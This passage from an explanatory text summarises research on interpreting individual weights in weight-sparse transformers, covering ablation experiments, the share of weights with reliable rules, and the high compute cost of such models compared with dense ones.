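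Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, went further and tried to explain single weights. They removed one weight at a time, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this undid. On text that the rule-writing model hadn't seen, 9.6% of the non-zero weights in a weight-sparse model trained on simple stories had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, the figure was 15%.

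Weight-sparse models are also slow. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because their zeros are scattered in patterns that current hardware can't exploit. An engineer looking for speed would reject this kind of sparsity, even though there is stronger evidence that it makes a model's workings easier to follow than there is for relufication.
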